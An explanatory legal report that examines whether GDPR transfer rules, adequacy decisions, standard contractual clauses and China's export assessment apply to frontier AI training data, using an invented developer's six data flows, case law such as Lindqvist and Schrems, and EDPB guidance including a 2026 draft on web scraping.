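# Could Data-Transfer Rules Such as Adequacy Decisions and Standard Contractual Clauses Govern Training Data for Frontier AI Models?

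## How training data crosses borders and who answers for it

Data-transfer rules, a part of data protection law, determine whether information about people may leave the territory whose law protects it. In the European Union they form one chapter of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and companies mostly comply in two ways. They can send data to a country with an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission (the EU's executive) that the country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Or they can sign standard contractual clauses, terms the Commission has adopted that bind sender and recipient to protect the data. China also restricts exports and requires a security assessment by its Cyberspace Administration before some data can leave.

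Data-transfer rules developed around ordinary commerce. The main guidance on what counts as a transfer is *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Examples in the guidelines include a dress ordered online, a hotel booking in New York and a staff database. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, learn from much larger and more mixed data. Whether the same rules can govern that data depends first on how developers build a model and which borders the data cross in the process.

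### From corpus to deployed model

In pre-training, the first stage of training a model, a developer gathers a corpus of text, images, audio or other data and has the model predict it piece by piece. After each batch, the developer slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setting as data centres full of specialised chips, with large corpora scraped from the web. The chips have to synchronise after every batch, which requires such fast connections that in 2024 pre-training still needed large centralised sites. The scale has kept growing. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026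 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Developers therefore bring the corpus to the computers, wherever the people whose data it contains live.

Iacob and colleagues propose federated learning, in which the data stay with their owners and partly trained models move instead. They cite the GDPR's limits on cross-border transfer among the legal differences such a system would have to accommodate. However, their experiments used models of 75 to 250 million weights, far smaller than frontier models.

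After pre-training, the developer adjusts the model with fine-tuning data, a smaller, selected dataset that might contain good answers to hard questions or recordings in a dialect the model handles badly. This data matters a great deal despite its size. barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the Safety Report's finding that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Fine-tuning data is relevant to transfer law because developers choose it deliberately, often from their own users or from people they pay, so they tend to know far better whose data they hold than they do with a web crawl.

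Much fine-tuning data depends on labelling, in which people write example answers, rate the model's replies or mark what a picture shows. To deploy the model, the developer copies its weights to the data centres that serve users. Those data centres store new conversations, some of which become fine-tuning data for the next model.

Labelling has the best-documented geography of these stages. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays an October 2026 Reuters report that more than 900,000 freelancers work on Outlier, a platform of the US company Scale AI, making training data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. The freelancers have privacy rights too, and the complaints, which the privacy group noyb filed in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, allege that Outlier logs their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Labelling thus creates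 a second set of personal data, about the labellers, alongside the material they label.

Kenya is another centre of the trade. Koebler (2026) found in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan workers still do underpaid work behind AI training and moderation. In February 2026, workers at Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing firm, told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched intimate footage from Meta's camera glasses. They labelled, described and categorised objects in images and video to train Meta's AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. Meta then ended the contract, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*.

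### Six flows of one invented developer

An invented company, Northmere, makes it possible to try each rule on the same facts. The parent, Northmere Inc., trains its models in the United States. A subsidiary in Dublin, Northmere Ireland, runs the company's chatbot for European users. Six flows of data feed the models or follow from them:

- (a) Engineers at the US parent run a crawler, a program that downloads public web pages. Many of the pages are European: forum posts, local news, club newsletters, staff directories.
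- (b) A German company that operates a question-and-answer forum sells Northmere Inc. its archive, user names included.
- (c) European users talk to the chatbot, and the parent wants their conversations for training.
- (d) A company in Beijing has recorded local speakers, and Northmere wants the recordings in the United States to fine-tune a voice model.
- (e) A labelling contractor in Kenya opens European conversations on its screens and rates the chatbot's replies.
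- (f) Northmere copies the finished weights to data centres in other countries, so that users there get quick answers.

Flow (e) has close counterparts in practice. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal details, and rate the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

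### The roles that the law hands out

The GDPR's basic definitions are in *CHAPTER I*, as published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Chinese law uses the term "personal information". A person can be identified indirectly, for example through location data or an online identifier, so a forum post under a nickname may well qualify. The definition has no exception for information that is already public. Processing covers nearly anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting and sharing them. Northmere processes personal data when it crawls a page, and a labeller in Nairobi does so when reading a conversation.

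Responsibility then depends on whether an organisation is a controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, or a processor, which handles them on a controller's behalf. The EDPB treats these as functional concepts, so a party's role depends on what it actually does, whatever its contract calls it. The Kenyan contractor in flow (e) is a processor as long as it rates conversations to Northmere's instructions. If it kept copies to train its own product, it would be deciding why the data are used and would answer for that use as a controller.

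The German forum company in flow (b) is the controller of its archive, and Northmere Inc. becomes a separate controller when it decides to train on the copy. Flow (c) is harder because both companies belong to one group, but the EDPB's guidelines accept that companies in the same group may be separate controllers or processors. In one of the EDPB's examples, an Irish subsidiary stores staff records in its foreign parent's database, and the subsidiary is the controller while the parent is only a processor. Northmere Inc. could hardly claim to be only a processor, because it wants the conversations to build its own models, a purpose it chose itself.

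Transfer law adds two more roles. The exporter sends personal data abroad or gives someone abroad access to it, and the importer receives it. In flow (b), the forum company is the exporter and Northmere Inc. is the importer. In flow (e), the conversations may never leave a server in Dublin, but Northmere Ireland is still the exporter when it gives the contractor a login. A processor that passes data to a subcontractor abroad is also an exporter, and the EDPB holds the controller responsible alongside it. The crawl in flow (a) fits this scheme badly because it has an obvious importer but no European company that decided to send anything.

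The GDPR can apply to Northmere Inc. even though the company is in America. Article 3 also covers companies without an establishment in the EU when they process the data of people there in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there.

### Two separate questions

A company that wants to move European training data must meet two separate requirements. First, its use of the data must be lawful. The GDPR requires a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The company must also state a purpose that limits later uses, clearly inform the people concerned, and respect their rights, including access and erasure. Second, the data must be allowed to leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

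The CNPD's guidance for companies, *International data transfers* (2025), prescribes this "two-step assessment". The order of the steps comes from Article 44, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER V*, which permits a transfer only if the exporter and importer meet the chapter's conditions and makes those conditions "subject to the other provisions of this Regulation". A transfer tool, meaning any legal instrument that permits a transfer, satisfies only the second step.

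The German forum company and Northmere Inc. could sign valid standard contractual clauses for flow (b), and the sale would still be unlawful if the forum collected its users' posts to run a forum and has no legal basis for selling them as training material. In flow (c), a user in Lyon might freely agree that Northmere may train on her conversations, but Northmere Ireland would still need a transfer tool before sending them to California. The GDPR allows some transfers on consent alone where no adequacy decision or other safeguard exists, but she must explicitly consent to the transfer itself after being told of its risks.

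Adequacy decisions have the same limit. According to the CNPD, once the Commission has approved a country, a company may send data there as if it were sending them within the European Economic Area. The decision does nothing more, and every other duty that applies within the area still applies in full. For example, the CNPD advises that a European controller using an American cloud provider still needs the ordinary contract between controller and processor, even if the provider has joined the Data Privacy Framework, the 2023 arrangement under which self-certified US companies may receive EU personal data. Because these duties are separate from the transfer rules, they also protect people when no transfer takes place. The EDPB insists that a controller then remains fully accountable for what it does with the data, wherever it does it.

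Human review of chatbot conversations shows why the first question deserves as much attention as the second. OpenAI's reviewers do not see user names, and a filtering model first strips out personal information, though OpenAI says it can miss some. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about a user, which sometimes hints at where the person lives. She compares this with a September 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on the duty to tell people who will receive their data. The duty applies before any transfer, and the court assesses it from the controller's position, so it holds even if the recipient could not work out who wrote a prompt. Constantin herself applies the judgment to OpenAI, which is a natural step. The same reasoning would oblige Northmere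 to tell its European users about human review when it collects their conversations, before a contractor in Nairobi reads them.

*Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta's smart glasses* (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026), a written question from members of the European Parliament to the Commission, raised concerns about lawful processing, consent, transparency and transfers to non-EU countries. Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* noted in March 2026 that Kenya was still negotiating for an adequacy decision, so Meta would need contractual protections. Such a contract could bind Meta's subcontractor Sama to keep the footage secure, but it could not establish that a person filmed while undressing had been told about the recording or had agreed to it. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) report in *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny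 after report on AI glasses* that Meta says subcontractors review only content that users choose to share, which addresses the wearer's choice but not the consent of other people in the footage.

### Who carries the burden

Who judges a transfer depends on the tool used. For an adequacy decision, the Commission examines a country's rule of law, its regulators and its authorities' access to data, and must review its finding at least every four years. A company then needs no authorisation and only has to check that the decision covers its transfer. The decision for the United States covers only recipients that have certified themselves under the Data Privacy Framework, so Northmere Inc. would have to join the framework before it could benefit.

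Standard contractual clauses make the companies responsible for assessing a transfer. In flow (b), the German forum company would have to judge, before sending any data, whether American law might prevent Northmere from keeping its contractual promises, and cancel the transfer if no extra measure could solve the problem. That is a demanding assessment for a company that runs a forum. Under China's security assessment, a state agency makes the decision, so if the recordings in flow (d) fall into a category that needs review, the Beijing company cannot clear the transfer just by signing a contract with Northmere.

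A company that relies on an adequacy decision still bears the consequences if a court invalidates it. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the Commission's earlier adequacy decision for the United States, and the companies that had relied on it had to find another transfer tool or stop sending the data.

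## When moving training data counts as a transfer

A company needs an adequacy decision or a contract only if it is making a transfer. Several of the ways data is moved to train a frontier model may not legally count as transfers. Web crawling, which moves the most data, is the most doubtful case.

The GDPR uses the word "transfer" throughout its Chapter V, the part on exports, and never defines it. The EDPB concedes that this causes legal uncertainty and has asked the Commission to look at the point when it reviews the GDPR. Meanwhile the regulators apply three criteria, and a flow of data has to meet all of them:

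1. An exporter, which may be a controller or a processor, is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the personal data to a different controller or processor, the importer, or otherwise makes the data available to it.
3. The importer is in a third country, meaning one outside the European Economic Area, whether or not the GDPR also applies to the importer.

If a flow fails any of these criteria, Chapter V does not apply. The criteria are the regulators' interpretation, and a court could depart from them.

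The first criterion applies to each processing operation separately, so Northmere Inc. may be subject to the GDPR when it handles European conversations but not when it runs its American payroll. Under the second, the EDPB counts creating an account, granting access rights, accepting a request for remote access, or handing over the password to a file as making data available. Showing the data on a screen abroad is enough. The third criterion depends on where the importer is, even if the importer already has to obey the GDPR. The EDPB is concerned that local law may let a government read the data, and that European regulators may struggle to enforce anything against a company with no presence in Europe.

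### Sales, conversations and labelling

Flow (b), the sale of the German forum's archive to Northmere Inc., is a transfer as long as the archive still contains personal data. This is the easy case because it resembles one of the EDPB's examples, in which Maria, who lives in Italy, books a room in New York through a European travel agency. The agency and the hotel are separate controllers, and the hotel is in a third country, so the agency makes a transfer when it passes on her details. The forum company corresponds to the agency and Northmere Inc. to the hotel.

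If Maria instead books on the hotel's own website, there is no transfer, because she provides the data herself and the EDPB holds that people cannot be exporters of their own data. The New York hotel does not target or monitor people in Europe, so the GDPR does not apply to it. In another example, she orders a dress from a foreign shop that does target the EU market. This is not a transfer either, but the shop must comply with the rest of the GDPR.

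Whether flow (c) is a transfer therefore depends on which Northmere company the user is dealing with. Northmere Ireland, as controller of the conversations, makes a transfer when it gives them to its parent. If Northmere Inc. ran the European service itself and users typed straight into its systems, it would be in the same position as the dress shop on the EDPB's reasoning, and the same conversations would reach the same American servers without a transfer. Berlin's regulator nonetheless accused the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek of unlawful transfers in 2025. A user who tells the chatbot about her sister's illness does not become an exporter either, because the GDPR does not cover what people do in a purely personal capacity.

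Rearranging the group in this way would not free Northmere from the GDPR's other duties, which can stop a training plan by themselves. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that AI agents read on a user's behalf. It objected that such training breaches the GDPR and intrudes on users and the people who write to them, an objection that would apply even if all the servers were in Ireland.

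The Kenyan contractor's login in flow (e) matches the EDPB's example of a support company in a third country that opens its European clients' data remotely, and the EDPB counts each such access as a transfer. It does not count it as a transfer when an employee of a Polish company opens the company's databases from a laptop on a business trip, because the employee is part of the controller and no second party receives the data.

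Whether labelling abroad counts as a transfer depends on how the labellers are hired. Letting the Kenyan raters read the data would be a transfer if Northmere Ireland hired them through a Kenyan company, even one in its own group, but not if it employed them directly. *Are we making a restricted transfer*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws the same line. It counts access from abroad by a self-employed contractor as a transfer, but not access by an employee doing the same work. So a developer that uses freelance labellers abroad would have to treat each of them as an importer, even though the text on the screen and the government that might demand it are the same as for an employee.

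The EDPB says that in the employee's case the controller must still weigh the risks of the foreign country under the GDPR's general duties on security and accountability. The controller may have to conclude that staff cannot take laptops there, or that the work would be unlawful there. But it makes that judgement without a counterparty or a contract.

Storing data with a foreign company's European subsidiary is another borderline case. The EDPB gives the example of a Danish company whose EU processor has a foreign parent and is subject to foreign law. Storing data with that processor is not a transfer as long as nobody outside the EU has access to it. If the processor discloses the data to a foreign government on demand, that disclosure is a transfer. Northmere Ireland could therefore store its conversations with the Irish arm of an American cloud company without a transfer tool, as long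 as it had first checked that the provider could be trusted to refuse such demands or handle them properly.

### Lindqvist and the open web page

Publishing personal data on a web page makes it available to everyone, but it is unclear whether that counts as making it available to an importer. The leading authority is *Lindqvist* (2003), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), describes the facts. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues, with names, hobbies and some telephone numbers. The Swedish authorities fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450, partly for transferring data to third countries without permission. She appealed, and the Swedish court asked the CJEU whether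 uploading the pages had been a transfer.

In the EU Court of Justice's Lindqvist case, the Commission and Sweden argued that putting personal data on a web page accessible from third countries was a transfer, even if nobody there ever opened the page. The Dutch government thought that "transfer" meant deliberately sending data to a third country. The British government distinguished sending data to a third country from making it accessible there.

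The CJEU held that there was no transfer, and two of its reasons matter for crawling. First, a reader in another country had to seek out Lindqvist's pages and received them through the hosting provider's computers rather than directly from her. Second, if every upload counted as a transfer to every country with an internet connection, a special regime for exports would become a general law of the internet. If the Commission then found that even one country protected data inadequately, the member states would have to keep all personal data off the web.

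The ruling is narrower than often assumed. It covers an individual who uploads data to a hosting provider established in the EU, and the court expressly left aside what hosting providers themselves do. The court also relied on the directive's age, since lawmakers in the early 1990s were unlikely to have had web pages in mind. That reason is weaker now because the lawmakers who adopted the GDPR in 2016 knew the web well, though their failure to define "transfer" may also suggest that they were content with the ruling. The argument from consequences is as strong as before, because a parish website is no more able to arrange safeguards with every country in the world than it was in 1998.

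Opinion on the ruling has moved back and forth since. In his 2015 article *After Safe Harbor*, Kelleher called it the "Lindqvist loophole" and thought it was probably still open. He found the ruling hard to reconcile with *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment in which the same court applied European law to a Californian search engine that searches through personal data in Spain. He also warned that uploading data with the intention that people outside the EU read them might breach a fundamental right, though the intention could be difficult to prove.

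The ICO once took the opposite view to the CJEU. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Manhattan (and Syrian) Transfer* (2020) quotes its guidance that putting personal data on a website "will often result in a restricted transfer", the British term for a transfer that the rules cover. The blog's author applied the CJEU's argument from consequences to the ICO itself, asking on what basis it was then sending his own data, through its website, to Syria, South Sudan and Cambodia.

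In its 2023 guidelines, the EDPB cites *Lindqvist* in a footnote as one of the few relevant cases and does not reject it. Zsolt Bártfai had objected in *Comments on the draft Guidelines 05/2021 of the European Data Protection Board* that the phrase "otherwise makes personal data available" would contradict the judgment if it covered data that people can merely access on a website. He thought the judgment also ruled out treating remote access as a transfer. The EDPB kept both the phrase and its position that remote access can be a transfer. The guidelines are consistent with *Lindqvist* if making data available means opening them to a particular recipient. Every method on the EDPB's list, from creating an account to providing a password, does that, but a public page has no particular recipient.

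### A crawl without an exporter

In flow (a), Northmere's crawler requests a page from a German sports club's website and the club's server returns it. Northmere Inc. is in the United States, so the third criterion is met. The second requires somebody other than Northmere to disclose the data, and there is no good candidate. A member who wrote about herself on the page cannot be the exporter of her own data. The club published the page to the world, which under *Lindqvist* is not a transfer. Northmere, which collected the page, cannot export data to itself. Without an exporter, the first criterion cannot be met either, so Chapter V does not apply.

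None of the EDPB's twelve examples involves a crawler. Under its guidelines, though, there is no transfer when no controller or processor sends the data or makes them available, "such as" when people hand over their own data. Since that is only an example, the rule could also cover a crawl. The comparison with Maria is also poor because she decided to deal with the dress shop and knows it has her address, while the people on the club's page did nothing and will probably never hear of Northmere. The worries behind the third criterion, foreign government access and weak enforcement, apply to a crawled page as much as to a purchased archive.

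The same forum posts can thus reach Northmere under different rules. If Northmere buys them from the forum company, the seller needs a transfer tool, but if Northmere crawls the forum itself, probably no one needs one. If it buys the posts from an American data broker that crawled them earlier, the sale is a transfer only if the GDPR covers the broker's own processing. A developer that wanted to avoid the paperwork of the first route would have a reason to prefer the other two, which would protect the forum's users no better.

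### Could the website operator be the exporter?

Read literally, the criteria could cover the sports club, because it is a controller under the GDPR and its server transmits the page to a separate controller in the United States. *Lindqvist* does not clearly protect a platform that runs its own servers, because the court left hosting providers out of its ruling.

The best support for this reading is a case about a login button. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-354/22* (2025), a man living in Germany visited a European Commission website that offered a "Sign in with Facebook" link. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, held that the Commission had "created the conditions for transmission" of his IP address to Meta in the United States, and ordered it to pay damages. The Commission had argued that Meta collected the data directly from the visitor.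 Mondaq's *EU Court Orders Damages for the Unlawful Transfer of Personal Data* reports that the court rejected this, although it was the man's own browser that sent the address. (The case arose under the parallel regulation that binds EU institutions, whose transfer rules closely match the GDPR's.)

A club that leaves its pages open also creates conditions in which a crawler can copy them, but unlike the Commission, which picked Meta and built a link to it, the club has not chosen a recipient. The EDPB draws a similar distinction in a footnote, attributing disclosures through cookies to the website operator, who chose to place them. Under current guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, the exporter is whoever "initiates" the transfer. As a rule of thumb, a company has not done so if it neither designed the arrangement nor chose the receiver. This guidance has no force in the EU, but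 its test fits the outcomes for both the parish pages and the login button, and under it the club is not an exporter.

Many website operators publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. An operator that admits Northmere's crawler by name and turns others away has at least chosen a receiver, so a court could treat it as an exporter. If the operator sells Northmere a private feed or gives it a login to a members' area, there is little room for dispute, because the operator is giving access to a named recipient, which is flow (b).

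If every operator of an open site counted as an exporter, the duty would also fall on people who cannot carry it out. The club's secretary does not know which crawlers will visit the site and has no contract with any of them. The club could comply only by blocking visitors from abroad.

### Crawlers and dataset hosts with European clients

A developer may not do its own crawling, and each way of delegating it changes the answer.

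If Northmere Inc. hires a French firm to crawl on its instructions, the GDPR applies to the firm's work because the firm is a processor established in the EU. When the firm delivers the pages to Northmere, it does what the EDPB describes in two examples, where a processor in the EU sends data back to a controller abroad. The EDPB counts both as transfers, even though the data in one example concern nobody in the EU. The ICO disagrees because the foreign controller initiated the return of its own data, and it notes that the EDPB's position is different. In the EU, then, hiring the French firm gives the crawl an exporter it would otherwise lack.

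In the reverse arrangement, Northmere Ireland commissions an American firm to crawl for it. The pages go straight from European websites to the United States, and the Irish company may not see them until later. In a closely matching ICO example, an Australian shop sells shoes to British customers and has an Australian processor run its website. The ICO finds a restricted transfer from the shop to the processor even though the customers' details go directly to the processor. By that reasoning, Northmere Ireland would be the exporter of pages it had never held. The EDPB also finds a transfer when a company subject to the GDPR engages a processor outside Europe, but it does not discuss data that bypass the company, so the point is less certain under EU law. The later delivery of the finished corpus to Dublin is an import and needs no transfer tool.

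An organisation in the EU might also crawl the web itself and host the resulting corpus for others to download. If anyone can download the files, the host can cite *Lindqvist* to argue that it is not making a transfer. Its argument is weaker than that of the parish volunteer in that case because it is an organisation, and if it compiled the corpus for developers around the world, Kelleher's warning about intended access from abroad also applies. If the host requires an account or a signed licence, it is giving access to a known recipient, which meets the EDPB's second criterion.

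Chapter V applies in all these arrangements because someone in Europe takes part in the work. It does not apply when a developer's own staff crawl the web from the United States on the company's own machines.

### When the GDPR still reaches the developer

Northmere Inc. may have to obey the GDPR even without a transfer. That depends on Article 3, under which the regulation can apply to the company in two ways.

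The first is an establishment in the EU. The GDPR covers processing in the context of that establishment's activities, even if the processing takes place elsewhere. Under the equivalent British rule, the ICO asks whether the work another part of the group does abroad is "inextricably linked" to the local establishment. Northmere Ireland earns its money by offering a model that learned from the crawl, and *Google Spain* suggests that a European court might find that link close enough. Northmere could answer that its engineers would have crawled the same pages even if the Dublin office had never opened. The argument for coverage seems stronger where the European business is large, since the subsidiary's service could not exist without the corpus.

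The GDPR also applies to a company with no EU office when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Northmere's chatbot is such a service, so its European users' conversations are covered. Whether the crawl is covered is less certain, because most of the people whose pages it copies are not customers, and copying pages in bulk is not obviously monitoring. A crawler that returned to the same profiles every week would look much more like monitoring.

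Because the EDPB looks at each processing operation separately, whether the GDPR applies to a laboratory's work can change over time. If the laboratory has no European office or users when it crawls, it is like the New York hotel, and the GDPR, including Chapter V, does not apply. If it opens a European service two years later and is still training on the stored corpus, the GDPR may well apply to the storage and training from then on.

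Where the GDPR covers the crawl, Northmere Inc. must weigh the risks of processing data abroad, just as an employer must when its staff open its data there. It should also normally tell people that it processes their data outside the EU. Northmere assesses its own compliance with these duties, whereas in a transfer an exporter in Europe has to satisfy itself about the recipient.

Chapter V can also apply at the next step, when a company passes the data to a processor. In another version of the dress example, the foreign shop hires a processor outside Europe to handle its orders. The EDPB holds that the shop is making a transfer to that processor, even if both companies are in the same country. So if the GDPR covers Northmere Inc.'s corpus and Northmere rents computers from another American company, it makes a transfer when it copies the corpus to that cloud provider. The 2021 standard clauses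 fit this transfer awkwardly, because the Commission wrote them for importers that are not subject to the GDPR, and a cloud provider working on such a corpus may be subject to it. Northmere makes no transfer if it trains in its own data centre. Under the same rule, Northmere Inc. is the exporter in flow (e) if it, rather than its Irish subsidiary, hires the Kenyan contractor.

### The 2026 draft on scraping

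In July 2026 the regulators addressed scraping directly, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft assigns roles according to who makes the decisions:

- A scraper that builds a dataset on the developer's documented instructions, including which sources and types of data to collect, may be a processor. The developer is the controller.
- If a developer trains on a dataset that someone else has already scraped, each is a controller for its own processing. The scraper is in principle not responsible for what the developer does with the data.
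- If the two decide together what to collect and why, they are joint controllers, even when one only scrapes and the other only trains.

The EDPB's draft guidelines do not cover data brokers that scrape and hold datasets for others without training models themselves. They also exclude an organisation's use of data it already holds, such as the forum company's decision to sell its own archive. For a bought dataset, the draft therefore applies mainly to the buyer. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) suggests that developers may want to investigate where a dataset came from, because they are independently responsible for their own use of it. The EDPB recommends that the developer publish a way to contact the controller that supplied the data.

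Under the draft, a developer that crawls the web can seldom rely on consent, so it will usually have to rely on a legitimate interest and show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest. It should set collection criteria in advance, filter out data it does not need and avoid sites that clearly oppose scraping. The website operator's choices also affect whether the crawl is lawful, without making the operator an exporter. If a platform forbids scraping for AI, its users cannot reasonably expect it, which counts against the developer. Users can reasonably expect scraping if the platform is open and has told them that others may scrape their content.

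The draft does not address whether a crawl from abroad is a transfer. It does not mention third countries, or Chapter V or Article 3 of the GDPR. It uses the word "transferred" when explaining how a scraper works, but only to mean that the program copies pages to a storage location, and the EDPB sets no condition on where that location is. The nearest link is indirect, in that developers must publish the information listed in Article 14, which includes any planned transfer to a recipient in a third country.

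The omission is weak evidence, because the guidelines are about lawfulness and data minimisation. Still, many of the largest developers are American, and if the regulators believed that every crawl from the United States was an export without a legal tool, these guidelines would have been the natural place to say so. The regulators do state that the GDPR applies in full when scraping involves personal data. A commentator in *Thought for the week* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes this as the main message for companies and thinks major structural changes in the final version are unlikely. The EDPB took comments from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December.

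For Northmere's flows, the EDPB's criteria give these results:

| Flow | Exporter | Importer | Transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Northmere Inc. crawls European pages itself | None, unless a court treats site operators as exporters | None; Northmere Inc. collects the pages | Probably not |
| (a) A French contractor crawls for Northmere Inc. | The French contractor | Northmere Inc. | Yes |
| (b) The German forum company sells its archive | The forum company | Northmere Inc. | Yes |
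| (c) Northmere Ireland passes conversations to its parent | Northmere Ireland | Northmere Inc. | Yes |
| (c) Northmere Inc. runs the European chatbot itself | None | None; Northmere Inc. collects from users | No |
| (e) A Kenyan contractor reads conversations on screen | Northmere Ireland, or Northmere Inc. if it hires the contractor | The Kenyan contractor | Yes |

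## How adequacy decisions work and what they would do for training data

An adequacy decision is the easiest transfer tool for the German forum company's sale of its archive, flow (b), and the Irish subsidiary's handover of chatbot conversations to its American parent, flow (c), because the Commission has already done the legal work. But the Commission studies a country, and the people in the archive have more reason to care what the buyer does with their data.

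### How the Commission makes and withdraws a decision

Article 45 of the GDPR lets the Commission approve transfers of personal data to a whole country, a territory, a sector of a country's economy or an international organisation. The Commission must examine the state's access to data, the independence and powers of the regulators, how the authorities apply the country's laws, whether people can enforce their rights there, what limits apply to sending the data on to other countries, and which treaties the country has joined. It does not have to consider what any particular recipient wants the data for.

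The Commission drafts an adequacy decision, the EDPB gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the draft, and the Commission adopts it, according to a University of Groningen textbook. Neither the EDPB nor the European Parliament has a veto. The Commission adopted its current decision for the United States in July 2023, two months after the Parliament passed a critical resolution.

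An adequacy decision binds national regulators. A German regulator who thinks American law inadequate cannot forbid a transfer that the decision on the United States covers. The regulator has to take those doubts to a national court, which can refer them to the CJEU, the only court that can declare the decision invalid.

The Commission must monitor approved countries continuously between its regular reviews. It first reviewed the American decision in 2024 and concluded that the US authorities had put the main elements of the framework in place. It also recommended that American and European regulators write common guidance on the key requirements, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. If a country's protection weakens, the Commission can suspend or repeal the decision, immediately in an emergency. It can also narrow the decision's scope or attach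 conditions.

### What "essentially equivalent" requires

The standard comes from *Schrems I* (2015), the first of two cases that began when the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. The CJEU held that a foreign country may protect people by different means from the EU's if those means work in practice. The test is whether the foreign system as a whole, including supervision and enforcement, delivers the required level of protection. The Commission summarises the test this way in *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023), its decision on the Data Privacy Framework.

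The court applied the standard to Safe Harbour, a decision from 2000 that relied on American companies certifying themselves. It accepted that self-certification can be adequate in principle, but struck down Safe Harbour mainly because it did not limit American surveillance powers (Nash, 2025, *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*). Its replacement, Privacy Shield, had stricter rules for companies and an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance.

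In *Schrems II* (2020) the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield too. It found that American law did not limit intelligence agencies to the access that was necessary and proportionate. It also found that Europeans could not bring a case before a body with the guarantees of a court, because the scheme's ombudsperson was not independent and could not issue decisions binding on the agencies.

The court's main objection in both cases was to what the US government could do with the data. The court has never had to decide whether a country's rules on commercial reuse, the part of the law that matters most for training, are equivalent to the EU's. That question may come up, because in 2025 Japan's privacy regulator proposed to drop the consent requirement for some sharing of personal data that serves only to produce statistics, a category in which it included some AI development. If a country with an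 adequacy decision rewrites its law in favour of AI developers, the Commission has to judge whether the country's system as a whole is still equivalent to the EU's.

### Which countries have a decision

Adequacy decisions made before the GDPR remain in force under it. They cover Andorra, Argentina, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay, along with commercial organisations in Canada. *Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision*, from Slovakia's data protection office, also lists Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the American framework, which the Commission added under the GDPR. The Commission approved the European Patent Organisation in 2025 and Brazil in January 2026.

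Some of these decisions are partial. An exporter to Canada must check that the buyer is a commercial organisation subject to the federal privacy law, and the Japanese decision covers businesses under Japan's privacy law but not public bodies. Countries with full or partial decisions held 9.2% of the world's population outside the European Economic Area in October 2025, before Brazil joined, according to *Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers*, from the law firm Freshfields. They include the United States and Britain, where many frontier developers work. China, the other main centre of frontier training, has no adequacy decision. Kenya and India have none either, so a direct transfer to the labellers in flow (e) would not be covered.

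The Commission renewed its adequacy decision for the UK in December 2025, extending it until December 2031. By then Parliament had changed Britain's own test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a minister deciding whether to approve a foreign country for British data asks whether its protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's. Companies that rely on contracts have to apply the same test. Ministers also monitor approved countries continuously, instead of reviewing them every four years, and can change or withdraw an approval at any time. Freshfields thought it unclear whether this would lead Britain to approve countries that the EU has not.

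If it did, the difference would matter for a corpus. Suppose Northmere opened a laboratory in London and bought the German archive there. The archive would enter Britain under the EU's decision, and British rules would then decide where it could go. The Commission knew about the new test when it renewed its decision, so it evidently thought the risk acceptable, but it can revisit that view before 2031.

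### How an American company joins the framework

The American decision covers only certified companies because the Commission approved a set of privacy principles that the US Department of Commerce issued, along with the system for enforcing them, rather than American law in general.

To join, Northmere Inc. would have to be subject to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, or to the Department of Transportation, which handles airlines. It would publish a privacy policy committing it to the principles, name an independent body to hear complaints, and either check its own compliance or hire an outside reviewer. It would then tell the Department of Commerce what data it expects to receive and what it would use the data for. European exporters could start sending data once the department had checked the submission and added Northmere to a public list. Northmere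 would have to certify again every year. Joining is voluntary, but once a company has made these promises, the FTC can treat breaking them as a deceptive practice.

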